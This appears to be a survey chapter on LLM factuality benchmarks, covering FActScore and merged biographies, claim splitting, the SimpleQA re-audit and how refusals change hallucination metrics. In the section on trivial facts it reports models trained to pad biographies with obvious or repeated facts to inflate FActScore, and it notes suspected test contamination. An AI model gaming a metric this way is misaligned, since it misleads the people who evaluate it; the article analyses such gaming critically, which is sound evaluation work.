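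Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automatic checkers. They report an error below two points, but that figure depends on choosing the best checker for each system after seeing the human scores. The checker that came within 1.4 points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored Perplexity 9.9 points too low.

### True facts about the wrong person

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by Meta's Llama 2 13B, which says that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages for two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. Each fact in the biography matches one of the two pages, so its FActScore is 100%, although no such man existed.

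This kind of biography is an entity merge in generated text. It joins two different people, whereas the merged Wikidata records described earlier join duplicates of the same thing. Checking citations would not reveal the error either, because every sentence could cite a page that supports it.

Chiang and Lee apply FActScore as Min and colleagues define it, with all of Wikipedia as the source. The original automatic checkers were stricter and took passages only from the person's own page. With the swimmer's page, they should reject the claim of a death in 1970. But a name alone isn't enough to determine which page to use. If the benchmark had stored the coach's page, the checkers would reject almost every claim in an accurate biography of the swimmer.

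D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee's alternative, chooses the page after reading the biography:

1. Split the biography into atomic facts, as before.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. The Hanley biography has one group. A text that clearly introduces a swimmer and then a coach has two.
3. Link each group to the real person whose page fits its facts best.
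4. Check each fact against that person's page only, and divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts.

Wikipedia as a whole supports any fact that one person's page supports, so D-FActScore cannot be higher than FActScore if the labels are consistent.

Another of their examples is a biography of John Hemming, a British historian and explorer, that takes the details of his schooling from two other people with the same name. The table reduces the biography to seven facts.

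| Fact | Supported by any John Hemming's page | Supported by the explorer's page |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 5 January 1935 | Yes | Yes |
| Historian | Yes | Yes |
| Explorer | Yes | Yes |
| Born in Vancouver | Yes | Yes |
| Raised in England | Yes | Yes |
| Attended Clapham Grammar School | Yes | No |
| Physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford | Yes | No |
| Score | 7/7 = 100% | 5/7 = 71% |

Chiang and Lee report the same two scores for the full paragraph. The result depends on the third step, which picks the most favourable page. The biography could score as little as 1/7, or 14%, against the page of the Hemming with the physics degree.

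D-FActScore detects false combinations only when they involve different people. The paper's counterexample is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link between them is false, and neither score would detect the error.

### Five models and 500 shared names

To measure how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee drew 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a title. On average, 4.6 people shared each name. For each name, a search system retrieved five Wikipedia passages, and the model had to write a biography using only those passages. Each passage kept its title, such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", so the model could tell namesakes apart. But the prompt asked for a biography of "the person", which encourages a model to describe only one person.

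Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models, and an automatic version of D-FActScore then scored the same texts. The last two columns give the annotators' average counts per biography.

| Model | FActScore, human (%) | D-FActScore, human (%) | FActScore, automatic (%) | D-FActScore, automatic (%) | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
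| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama's score fell by 16 points and Tulu's by nearly nine. Both models often presented facts about several people as if they were all about one person. ChatGPT usually described people with the same name separately, and its score fell by six points.

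The change of definition also reversed the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama copied more sentences directly from the passages, which helps under FActScore, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. The reversal is less certain than the gaps, because Llama's lead under FActScore was only 2.9 points and the automatic version put Tulu slightly ahead under both scores.

Two annotators labelled ten of the biographies from each model. Their agreement on how many people a biography described was 90% for Llama and Tulu and 100% for ChatGPT. Their agreement on the labels of single facts was 74% for Llama, 85% for Tulu and 84% for ChatGPT. Agreement on facts was lowest for Llama, the model that merged people most, perhaps because a merged biography can fit two people about equally well. Annotators who link it to different people will disagree about many of its facts, so the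 exact size of Llama's gap is uncertain.

The automatic version counts people well but misses many errors. Its count of people per biography correlated at 0.93 with the annotators' count, and its D-FActScores correlated at 0.75 with theirs. However, it found a gap of only nine points for Llama, where the annotators had found 16. Chiang and Lee then used it to score all five models on the full set of names.

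| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.7 | 95.2 | 1.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0 | 87.7 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 94.2 | 88.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94.8 | 86.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.6 | 86.0 | 8.6 |

Llama 2 70B, about five times the size of the 13B version, was hardly better. According to the paper's abstract, the four open models lost over ten points, but only Llama 2 13B lost that much, in the human check and in an automatic run with different sample biographies in the prompt. All five models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models merge people.

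They also do not apply to ordinary biographies, because every name in the test was ambiguous. If only 5% of a benchmark's names caused this much confusion and the rest caused none, Llama's 16-point gap would shrink to 0.8 points.

Most benchmarks of this kind avoid the problem by design. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept only people whose names lead to a single Wikipedia page. *Beyond Questions* (2026) has a language model rate how ambiguous each name is before including it. *It's All Training* (2026) checks every fact against the article the name came from. Merged biographies therefore probably do little to inflate published scores, but those scores can't show whether a model would confuse two people with the same name.

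### How finely the text is split

Other choices in the same procedure affect the scores of ordinary biographies too. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used six methods to split the same biographies into facts. Twelve models had written the biographies, which covered 500 people. The average FActScore differed between methods. The coarsest method produced 20.0 facts per biography that the original sentences stated, and the finest produced 42.3. The finest also gave a lower FActScore than most of the others.

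Some of the differences came from mistakes in splitting. One grammar-based method turned a mention of civil rights into the fact "Rights are civil". A Wikipedia biography is unlikely to confirm this, so the model being tested loses marks for something it didn't write.

Two correct ways of splitting a text into claims can also produce different scores. For example, a text might say that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows that one existing method treats this as two claims. TriQua's own method counts four, because it treats the date and the exclusion as separate claims. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 50% under the existing method and 75% under TriQua's.

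They compared both ways of counting with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies, using five open models as checkers. When they counted the parts of a claim separately, the automatic score differed from the human score by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points per biography, depending on the checker. When they counted each claim as a whole, the difference was 9.2 to 10.1 points. This does not prove that smaller units are better, because the human scores came from the original FActScore data and were themselves based on small atomic facts.

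Fine splitting can work badly outside biographies. *MedScore* (2025) applied FActScore's method to answers from a medical chatbot, and annotators judged 81.3% of the resulting claims invalid. They checked only three answers, so the true share could be quite different. The splitting method also does not always change the score much. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B scored 54.0% with FActScore's original splitting and 53.9% with the finest method from the earlier comparison.

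### Whether pronouns are replaced

Splitting can also separate a fact from the words needed to understand it. "She has appeared in several television series" is hard to check without knowing who "she" is. Decontextualising a fact means rewriting it so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Susan Sarandon".

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) measured the effect on biographies from the same 12 models. It varied the order of splitting and rewriting, and whether the checker also saw the surrounding context.

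| Facts to check | Context shown to the checker | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | None | 33.0 |
| Split only | Original sentence | 41.5 |
| Split, then rewritten | None | 46.0 |
| Rewritten, then split | None | 44.6 |
| Rewritten, then split | Rewritten sentence | 61.5 |

The highest score is almost twice the lowest for the same biographies. In a separate comparison of single facts before and after rewriting, 19% of the verdicts changed, mostly from unsupported to supported. About half of the changes to supported involved replacing a pronoun.

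These biographies have no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which score is closest to the truth. The checker was a small model from 2023. Its prompt already named the person, so a stronger checker might have worked out who "she" was, and rewriting would then matter less.

Rewriting can also lower a score. The checker accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected the rewritten version, which said that Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote for the newspaper of Wesleyan University. The added words can also be wrong. One rewritten fact about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera used a different wrestler's real name, and the checker rejected the whole statement even though the original fact, that he began a wrestling career, was true.

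Replacing a pronoun with a name is not enough to catch a biography that merges two people. "He died in 1970" becomes "Dick Hanley died in 1970", which the coach's page still supports. *Molecular Facts* (2024) proposes adding just enough detail to identify the person. "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" would correctly fail. Too much detail makes a fact harder to check and an error harder to locate, since any part of the longer statement could be false.

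### Trivial and repeated facts

Because FActScore gives every fact equal weight, a model can raise its score by including obvious facts, such as that the footballer Adil Rami is a professional player, belongs to a squad and plays in a league. Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write biographies this way. They also built a filter that removes facts true of almost anyone, such as "is a person", and facts that follow from other facts in the text.

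| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to be uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trained to be uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without the filter, GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 28 points higher than the much stronger Mistral did with normal biographies. A rise in FActScore is therefore poor evidence of better knowledge if the model's training rewarded a high FActScore.

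Filtering has a smaller effect on normal text. It lowered Mistral's score by 4.4 points, and it lowered the five FActScores that Wanner and colleagues calculated for their biographies by 0.5 to 3.7 points. The largest drop came when sentences were rewritten before being split, because rewriting adds the same background to sentence after sentence. For example, one biography of Dr. Dre produced several versions of the fact that he was a rapper.

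Splitting can create duplicates even without rewriting. Liu and colleagues' method extracts "played for Corinthians" twice from a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo won two trophies with the club Corinthians. Counting such repeats separately moved the method's scores 0.3 to 0.6 points further from the human scores.

Even after trivial facts are removed, the rest carry equal weight. In a biography of 40 facts, a wrong date of death and a wrong hobby each lower the score by 2.5 points. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes scores that account for each claim's importance, which also requires deciding what counts as important.

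## SimpleQA and its re-audit

Asking for one fact at a time avoids the difficulties of splitting up a biography. OpenAI took this approach in 2024 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that were each supposed to have one indisputable answer. A year later, Google researchers checked part of the set and published a smaller version, SimpleQA Verified. Removing doubtful questions and correcting answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points. But the researchers also changed the mix of questions, mostly in favour of harder ones, so the model's final score was only half a point higher than on the original.

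### How OpenAI built the benchmark

SimpleQA asks about obscure facts that anyone can look up, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's annotators had to write questions that made clear how precise the answer should be. For example, both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm answer the question of where Barack and Michelle Obama met, so annotators had to ask for the city or the company. They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and choose questions whose answers would not change over time.

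A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the annotators had found sources on at least two different websites.

The questions also had to be hard. Annotators saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A low score on SimpleQA therefore doesn't mean a model gets most everyday facts wrong. The news site The Decoder (2024) misread the results this way and later published a correction. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and o1-preview did best with 42.7%.

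To estimate how many faults remained, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 questions drawn at random. An LLM judge marked 56 of the answers wrong, and the researchers checked these by hand. The judge had rejected 15 correct answers. Another seven answers were incomplete, such as a year alone when the question also asked for the month, and six contradicted the source that the annotator had cited. The remaining 28 revealed real faults in the benchmark, so *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) puts the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

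Some of these questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying distance. For others, good sources gave different answers. Wikipedia and history.com, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A third group had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

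Because the sample was random, the estimate applies to the whole benchmark, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But the check could only find faults that led the third annotator to a different answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and all three annotators can copy the same mistake from one of its pages. The estimate could also be too low if the judge accepted any wrong answers. The true error rate is therefore more likely to be above 3% than below it.

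### The score after each stage

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe how they cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, and report Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score along the way. F1 on SimpleQA is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F1 is almost the same as its accuracy (on the final set, F1 is 55.6% and accuracy is 55.3%).

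| Stage | Questions left | F1 (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 | |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 | Sample |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 | Sample |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 | Sample |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 | Sample |
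| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 | Sample |
| Resolve conflicting sources, other than for numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 | Sample and reference answers |
| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 | Sample |
| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 | Accepted answers |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 | Sample |

The first five stages changed only which questions were in the set. They removed 3,108 questions, including 118 of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, but lowered Gemini's score by only 1.1 points.

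In the next two stages, the researchers looked for conflicts between the reference answers, the original source pages and the answers of several models with web search. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer, and corrected some of the remaining reference answers. They also removed 44 numeric questions because a source differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. Together, these changes raised F1 from 54.0% to 56.5%.

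Most of this gain may have come from removing questions rather than correcting answers. If the corrections changed none of Gemini's marks, the scores imply that it had been marked correct on about 31 of the first 101 questions and 20 of the other 44. Both shares are below its average, so removing these questions alone would raise its score. The paper doesn't report how many answers the researchers corrected, so the two effects can't be separated.

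The range stage is easier to interpret because it kept the same 1,073 questions and changed only what counted as correct. F1 rose by 1.9 points, or about 20 answers.

Finally, the researchers dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, to leave room for future models to improve. Gemini's score fell by 2.8 points because it had also answered nearly all of them correctly.

### How close a number has to be

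Under OpenAI's original grading rule, a number had to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. To find weak points in the grading, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade the same responses ten times and examined those where its verdicts varied most. Approximate numbers were one recurring cause of the variation, so the researchers added an acceptable range to each numeric reference answer, with a width that depends on the kind of number.

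| Kind of answer | Tolerance | Share of 201 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 44% |
| Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Quantities above 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | Excluded | 8% |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations bodies in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and a model answered 8,333. The reference falls in the middle group, so the judge accepts answers within 1% of it, or about 83. The model's answer is off by 51, so it passes under the new rule, though it failed under the old one.

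Whether the new verdict is better depends on what the benchmark should measure. If the true number is 8,282, "a total of 8,333" is as false as a date with the right year but the wrong day. But a model that comes within 1% has probably learned something about the subject, and published counts often differ slightly between sources.

The wider ranges are harder to defend. Another question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the benchmark's stored answer is 2,111,578. One model's answer was off by only 46, and rejecting it would seem harsh. But the accepted range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer of 2,010,000 would also pass despite being more than 100,000 too low.

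The ranges also don't always follow the scheme. For the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour, the reference answer is 105 km and the range is 103 to 107 km, or about 2% either way. An answer of 103 km passes, but it would fail with a tolerance of 1%.

The ranges also don't match the earlier check for conflicting sources, which kept numeric questions if the sources were within 5% of the reference. The tolerance for most of these answers is 1% or zero. Suppose one source gives a town's population as 5,000 and another gives 5,150. The question passes the check because the figures differ by 3%, but if the reference answer is 5,000, the benchmark will mark a model wrong for answering 5,150.

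Of the 201 answers, 96 belong to the two groups with a tolerance. If all of the roughly 20 answers that Gemini gained were among these 96, the new rule changed Gemini's mark on about one in five of them. For numerical answers like these, the old scores depended heavily on how close an answer had to be to count as correct.

A range doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and the reference answer is 33.7738, with a range from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Lilongwe is about 14 degrees south of the equator, and 33.77 is its longitude, so the grader will reject the correct latitude and accept the longitude. At least one clear error therefore remained after the re-audit.

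### Dates that are too precise or not precise enough

About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, compared with 22% in SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues found that some SimpleQA questions asked for a month and year, or for a full date, but had a reference answer that was more or less specific. They checked the sources and corrected these answers.

The two kinds of mismatch cause different errors. If a question asks for the month and year in which the invented painter Klara Weiss was born, and the reference answer is "14 March 1841", a strict judge might falsely reject "March 1841" because the day is missing. The new instructions guard against this by requiring only the information that the question asks for. If the question asks for the full date but the reference answer is only "1841", the judge can't check the day and month, so it may falsely accept "2 June 1841". No grading instruction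 can solve this, because the reference answer doesn't include the day and month.

The paper doesn't report how many dates the researchers corrected or how the corrections affected scores. Unlike numbers, dates also get no margin of error, so similar errors can be marked differently. P. N. Bhagwati, for example, was Chief Justice of India from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986. If a question asks how long his term lasted, 1 year and 160, 161 or 162 days are all accepted, but if it asks when his term began, the answer would have to give the exact day.

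### Why 12% is not the error rate of SimpleQA

The checks for conflicting sources cut the set from 1,218 questions to 1,073, a loss of 11.9%. This is not an estimate of how much of SimpleQA is faulty, which OpenAI put at about 3%, because the 1,218 questions were not a random sample. When Haas and colleagues chose between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Questions with wrong reference answers look difficult, as in Li's audit of Wikidata questions, so this rule tends to keep them.

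Keeping only the questions that all three models failed can more than double the share with wrong reference answers, even though the models and the reference answers stay the same. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and all three models fail those 30. If all three also fail the same 388 (40%) of the other 970 questions, 418 questions remain, and the 30 faulty ones make up 7.2% of them instead of 3%.

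The real effect was probably weaker, because the researchers used the difficulty rule only to choose within groups of questions and sometimes chose at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, hardly fell during these stages, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 3% and 12%.

The two figures also count different things. The 12% includes questions removed because sources disagreed, even if the reference answer was right, and some of the disagreement may have come from mistakes by the models that searched the web. But it leaves out the wrong answers that the researchers corrected, since those questions stayed in the set. The search for conflicts may also have found faults that OpenAI's third annotator missed. The original error rate could well be higher than 3%, but we can't tell from the 12% figure how much higher.

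*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a re-audit of a benchmark about long PDF documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but got no marks for. This finds errors efficiently, but the paper acknowledges that measuring the error rate of the whole benchmark would require a random audit. For SimpleQA, OpenAI used a random sample but may have checked it too lightly, while Google checked more thoroughly but started from a selected sample. Applying Google's checks to a few hundred random SimpleQA questions would give a much better estimate of the error rate than either audit.

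If any wrong reference answers remained, Google's last stage slightly raised their share by dropping 73 easy questions. A reference answer that several models match is almost never wrong, so the dropped questions were among the most reliable in the set.

### Why most scores barely moved

Haas and colleagues scored 13 models on both versions with the same judge. On average, F1 fell by 0.3 points. Nine models' scores changed by less than two points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The table shows the four significant changes and four others for comparison.

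| Model | SimpleQA F1 (%) | SimpleQA Verified F1 (%) | Change (points) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 | No |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 | No |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 | +1.9 | No |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 | Yes |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 | Yes |

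The five best models kept their order. Lower down, DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. The re-audit doesn't seem to have favoured Google's own best model, whose lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3 after Google's changes.

SimpleQA's faults affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than the net change of +0.5 points suggests. The early changes to the sample lowered the score by 1.1 points, resolving conflicting sources raised it by 2.5, accepting ranges raised it by 1.9, and dropping easy questions lowered it by 2.8. The two middle steps together added 4.4 points, but the other two offset most of that gain.

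The paper gives no such breakdown for the other models, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the three significant falls. GPT-4o was one of the models used to pick hard questions, so its score was bound to fall. The two Claude models come from the same company as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another of the models used, and may have similar gaps in their knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the third model, fits this explanation less well, because its score fell by only 1.4 points. If better labels helped the Claude models as they helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harder questions must have lowered their scores by more than the four points they lost overall.

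The rise for o4-mini is less certain, because it is the smallest of the four changes and could be due to chance. If the 13 comparisons were independent and nothing had really changed, there would still be about an even chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. A real change of two points would also often go undetected, because with only 1,000 questions the margin of error for a model that scores around 55% is about three points.

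### Scores in late 2026 and the limit set by wrong labels

Newer models have changed scores by far more than any of these corrections did. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those results are from December 2025, and the best score is almost certainly higher now. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 82.5%, but its table doesn't show how the model was tested. Access to web search would make a big difference, since Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools score almost perfectly.

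Scores from different sources are also hard to combine. According to its page *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI reports plain accuracy instead of F1 in its own tests of the benchmark. In August 2026, it also began telling models to guess rather than decline, and retired all its earlier scores. A rise from an old score to a new one may therefore come from the change in prompt.

Faulty questions account for a larger share of a model's marked errors as its score gets closer to 100%. If SimpleQA Verified still has 30 faulty questions in its 1,000, the rate that OpenAI estimated for the original, and models fail all of them, they make up 30 of the 450 marked errors, or 7%, for a model with 55% accuracy. The share rises to 11% at 72.1% accuracy and 17% at 82.5%, and it would reach 60% at 95%.

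In this example, a model that always told the truth would score 97%. If the faulty questions each had two right answers, with only one of them stored, it would match about half by luck and score 98.5%. More generally, if a share *e* of the questions is faulty and a truthful model matches the stored answer on a share *m* of those, its score is

ceiling = 1 − *e*(1 − *m*)

A score above this ceiling suggests that a model is repeating the benchmark's errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when people on the telephone have finished speaking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right, and notes that a model scoring much higher would have to agree with the labellers' mistakes. On SimpleQA Verified, a model could match one such mistake by answering that Lilongwe's latitude is 33.77. It could have learned this from the same website as the annotators, or from the benchmark itself.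 Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated, which usually means that the test questions were in its training data.

The near-perfect scores of models with search tools suggest that few reference answers in SimpleQA Verified contradict what is on the web. This evidence is weakened because the researchers had already used such models to decide which questions to remove or correct, and because a searching model can find the same page that misled the annotators. When a model scores 72% or even 82%, most of its answers marked wrong probably are wrong. Once scores pass about 95%, a one-point lead, or ten questions, could depend entirely on which model repeats more of the benchmark's mistakes.

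## Refusals and hedged answers

SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or "not attempted", which covers replies such as "I don't know". How a metric treats unattempted questions can change a comparison between models more than any correction to the reference answers. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have about the same hallucination rate when it is measured as the share of attempted questions answered incorrectly. When incorrect answers are instead divided by all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it didn't attempt, Claude's rate is a fifth of Gemini's.

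### Where one grade ends and the next begins

Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A contradiction makes the reply incorrect even if the model hedges, so a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. A reply is graded "not attempted" if it leaves out the reference answer without contradicting it.

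Expressing doubt alone doesn't change an answer's grade. The grading prompt uses the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. An answer of Malia and Sasha is graded correct even if the model adds that it would have to double-check, and an answer that a child may be called James is graded incorrect.

The repeated grading that led Haas and colleagues to add ranges for numbers also turned up replies that these rules didn't settle. Some were correct answers with extra information. For others, the judge's grades varied on whether the model had attempted an answer. For example, one question asks how many years Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, and the reference answer is 7. A model replied that the show never gives an exact number but makes clear he was there for a long time. In reply to a different question, another model said it could find no Colombian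 footballer called Juan Guzmán who was born in 1988, and suggested that he might have played at a lower level.

The researchers then told the judge to grade only the part of a reply that directly answers the question, and gave it more examples of refusals. They also changed the rule for replies that list several candidates. Under the original prompt, the judge marks a reply incorrect if it offers "Malia and Sasha", "Malia and Jackie", or "Joey and Malia" without choosing one. Under the new prompt, the judge marks such a reply "not attempted". If the model settles on one candidate, the judge grades that one.

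The new rule keeps a model from earning credit by listing guesses, but it also lets some vague replies avoid being marked incorrect. Read literally, it marks "possibly James" incorrect and "either James or Betsy, I'm not sure" not attempted, although both names in the second reply are wrong. Accuracy is the same either way, but the hallucination rate falls when a reply's grade changes from incorrect to not attempted.

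Denials are harder to classify. Under the new prompt, "Barack Obama does not have any children" counts as incorrect, while a reply that the model can't find any information about them counts as not attempted. The *Severance* reply falls in between, because it makes a claim about the show that is false if the reference answer is right. Haas and colleagues want soft refusals like this one to count as not attempted. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply that tries to correct the question as an attempt, because all the questions in that part of the benchmark have answers. Under this rule, a judge would probably call the *Severance* reply a hallucination.

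### Two models and three denominators

Haas and colleagues' results for two models show how much the treatment of refusals matters. The last three rows follow from the first two.

| | Claude Opus 4 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 35.5 | 98.9 |
| Questions answered correctly | 19.2 | 55.3 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 16.3 | 43.6 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of attempted questions | 45.9 | 44.1 |
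| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 20.2 | 97.5 |

When asked the same questions, Gemini gives a false answer 2.7 times as often as Opus 4, but an answer from either model is about equally trustworthy. The 1.8-point difference in their rates of false answers per attempt is well within the margin of error, since Opus 4 attempted only 355 questions.

The last row gives the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Opus 4 declines to answer four out of five of these questions, and Gemini almost never declines. This rate is a poor measure of how many false answers people receive. If Gemini correctly answered half of the questions it now gets wrong, its wrong answers would fall from 43.6% to 21.8% of all questions, but the rate would fall only from 97.5% to about 95%.

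The tie in accuracy per attempt also hides a difference in knowledge. Opus 4 chose to answer only 35.5% of the questions and was no more accurate on those than Gemini was on nearly the whole set. A risk-coverage curve, one of the measures in the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), would allow a fairer comparison because it gives a model's error rate at each share of questions answered. If Gemini answered only the 35.5% of questions on which its confidence was highest, its error rate would probably be well below 44%.

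The choice of denominator matters less when two models are equally knowledgeable. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), where models describe entities from a knowledge base, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching description for 38.80% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of all questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined more often. Llama also has the lower hallucination rate under the other two denominators.

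### The metrics in use

Benchmarks combine the same three counts in different ways. In the table, *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect answers and *n* the number of questions not attempted. The last column gives the probability of being correct that a guess must exceed to score better, on average, than declining.

| Metric | Formula | A guess helps if its chance of being right is above |
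|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*) | 0% |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*) | Half the model's current F1 |
| AA-Omniscience index | 100(*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *i* + *n*) | 50% |
| HalluLens hallucination rate | *i* / (*c* + *i*) | The model's current accuracy on attempted questions |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | *i* / (*i* + *n*) | No chance is high enough |

(AA-Omniscience also adds partly correct answers to both of its denominators.)

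Wei and colleagues warn that F1 always rewards a guess that is more than 50% likely to be right. The formula usually rewards much less likely guesses too. Its denominator is the number of questions attempted plus the number asked, so one more guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. With Opus 4's F1 of 28.3%, a guess raises the expected score if it is more than 14% likely to be right.

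AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 20 questions wrong and declines 30, for a rate of 20/50, or 40%. If it then answers one of the 30 correctly, the rate rises to 20/49, or 41%, even though it still gets only 20 questions wrong.

The index avoids this problem by adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues put 6,000 questions to 36 models and told them that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8 out of 100, and only three models scored above zero. The researchers acknowledge a limitation of this scoring: a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. But even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

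The results for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 repeat the pattern of Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Jackson and colleagues class Haiku among the more reliable models, but of the answers that were simply right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong.

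Readers can easily mix up these denominators. The website Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. It reports 1.51 false answers for every correct one, which is 86 divided by 57. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The site lists lower hallucination rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (50%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (36%).

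HalluLens reports refusals separately. Its short-answer test has 5,000 questions generated from Wikipedia. Most models have probably seen Wikipedia in training, so Bang and colleagues call any refusal on this test a false refusal.

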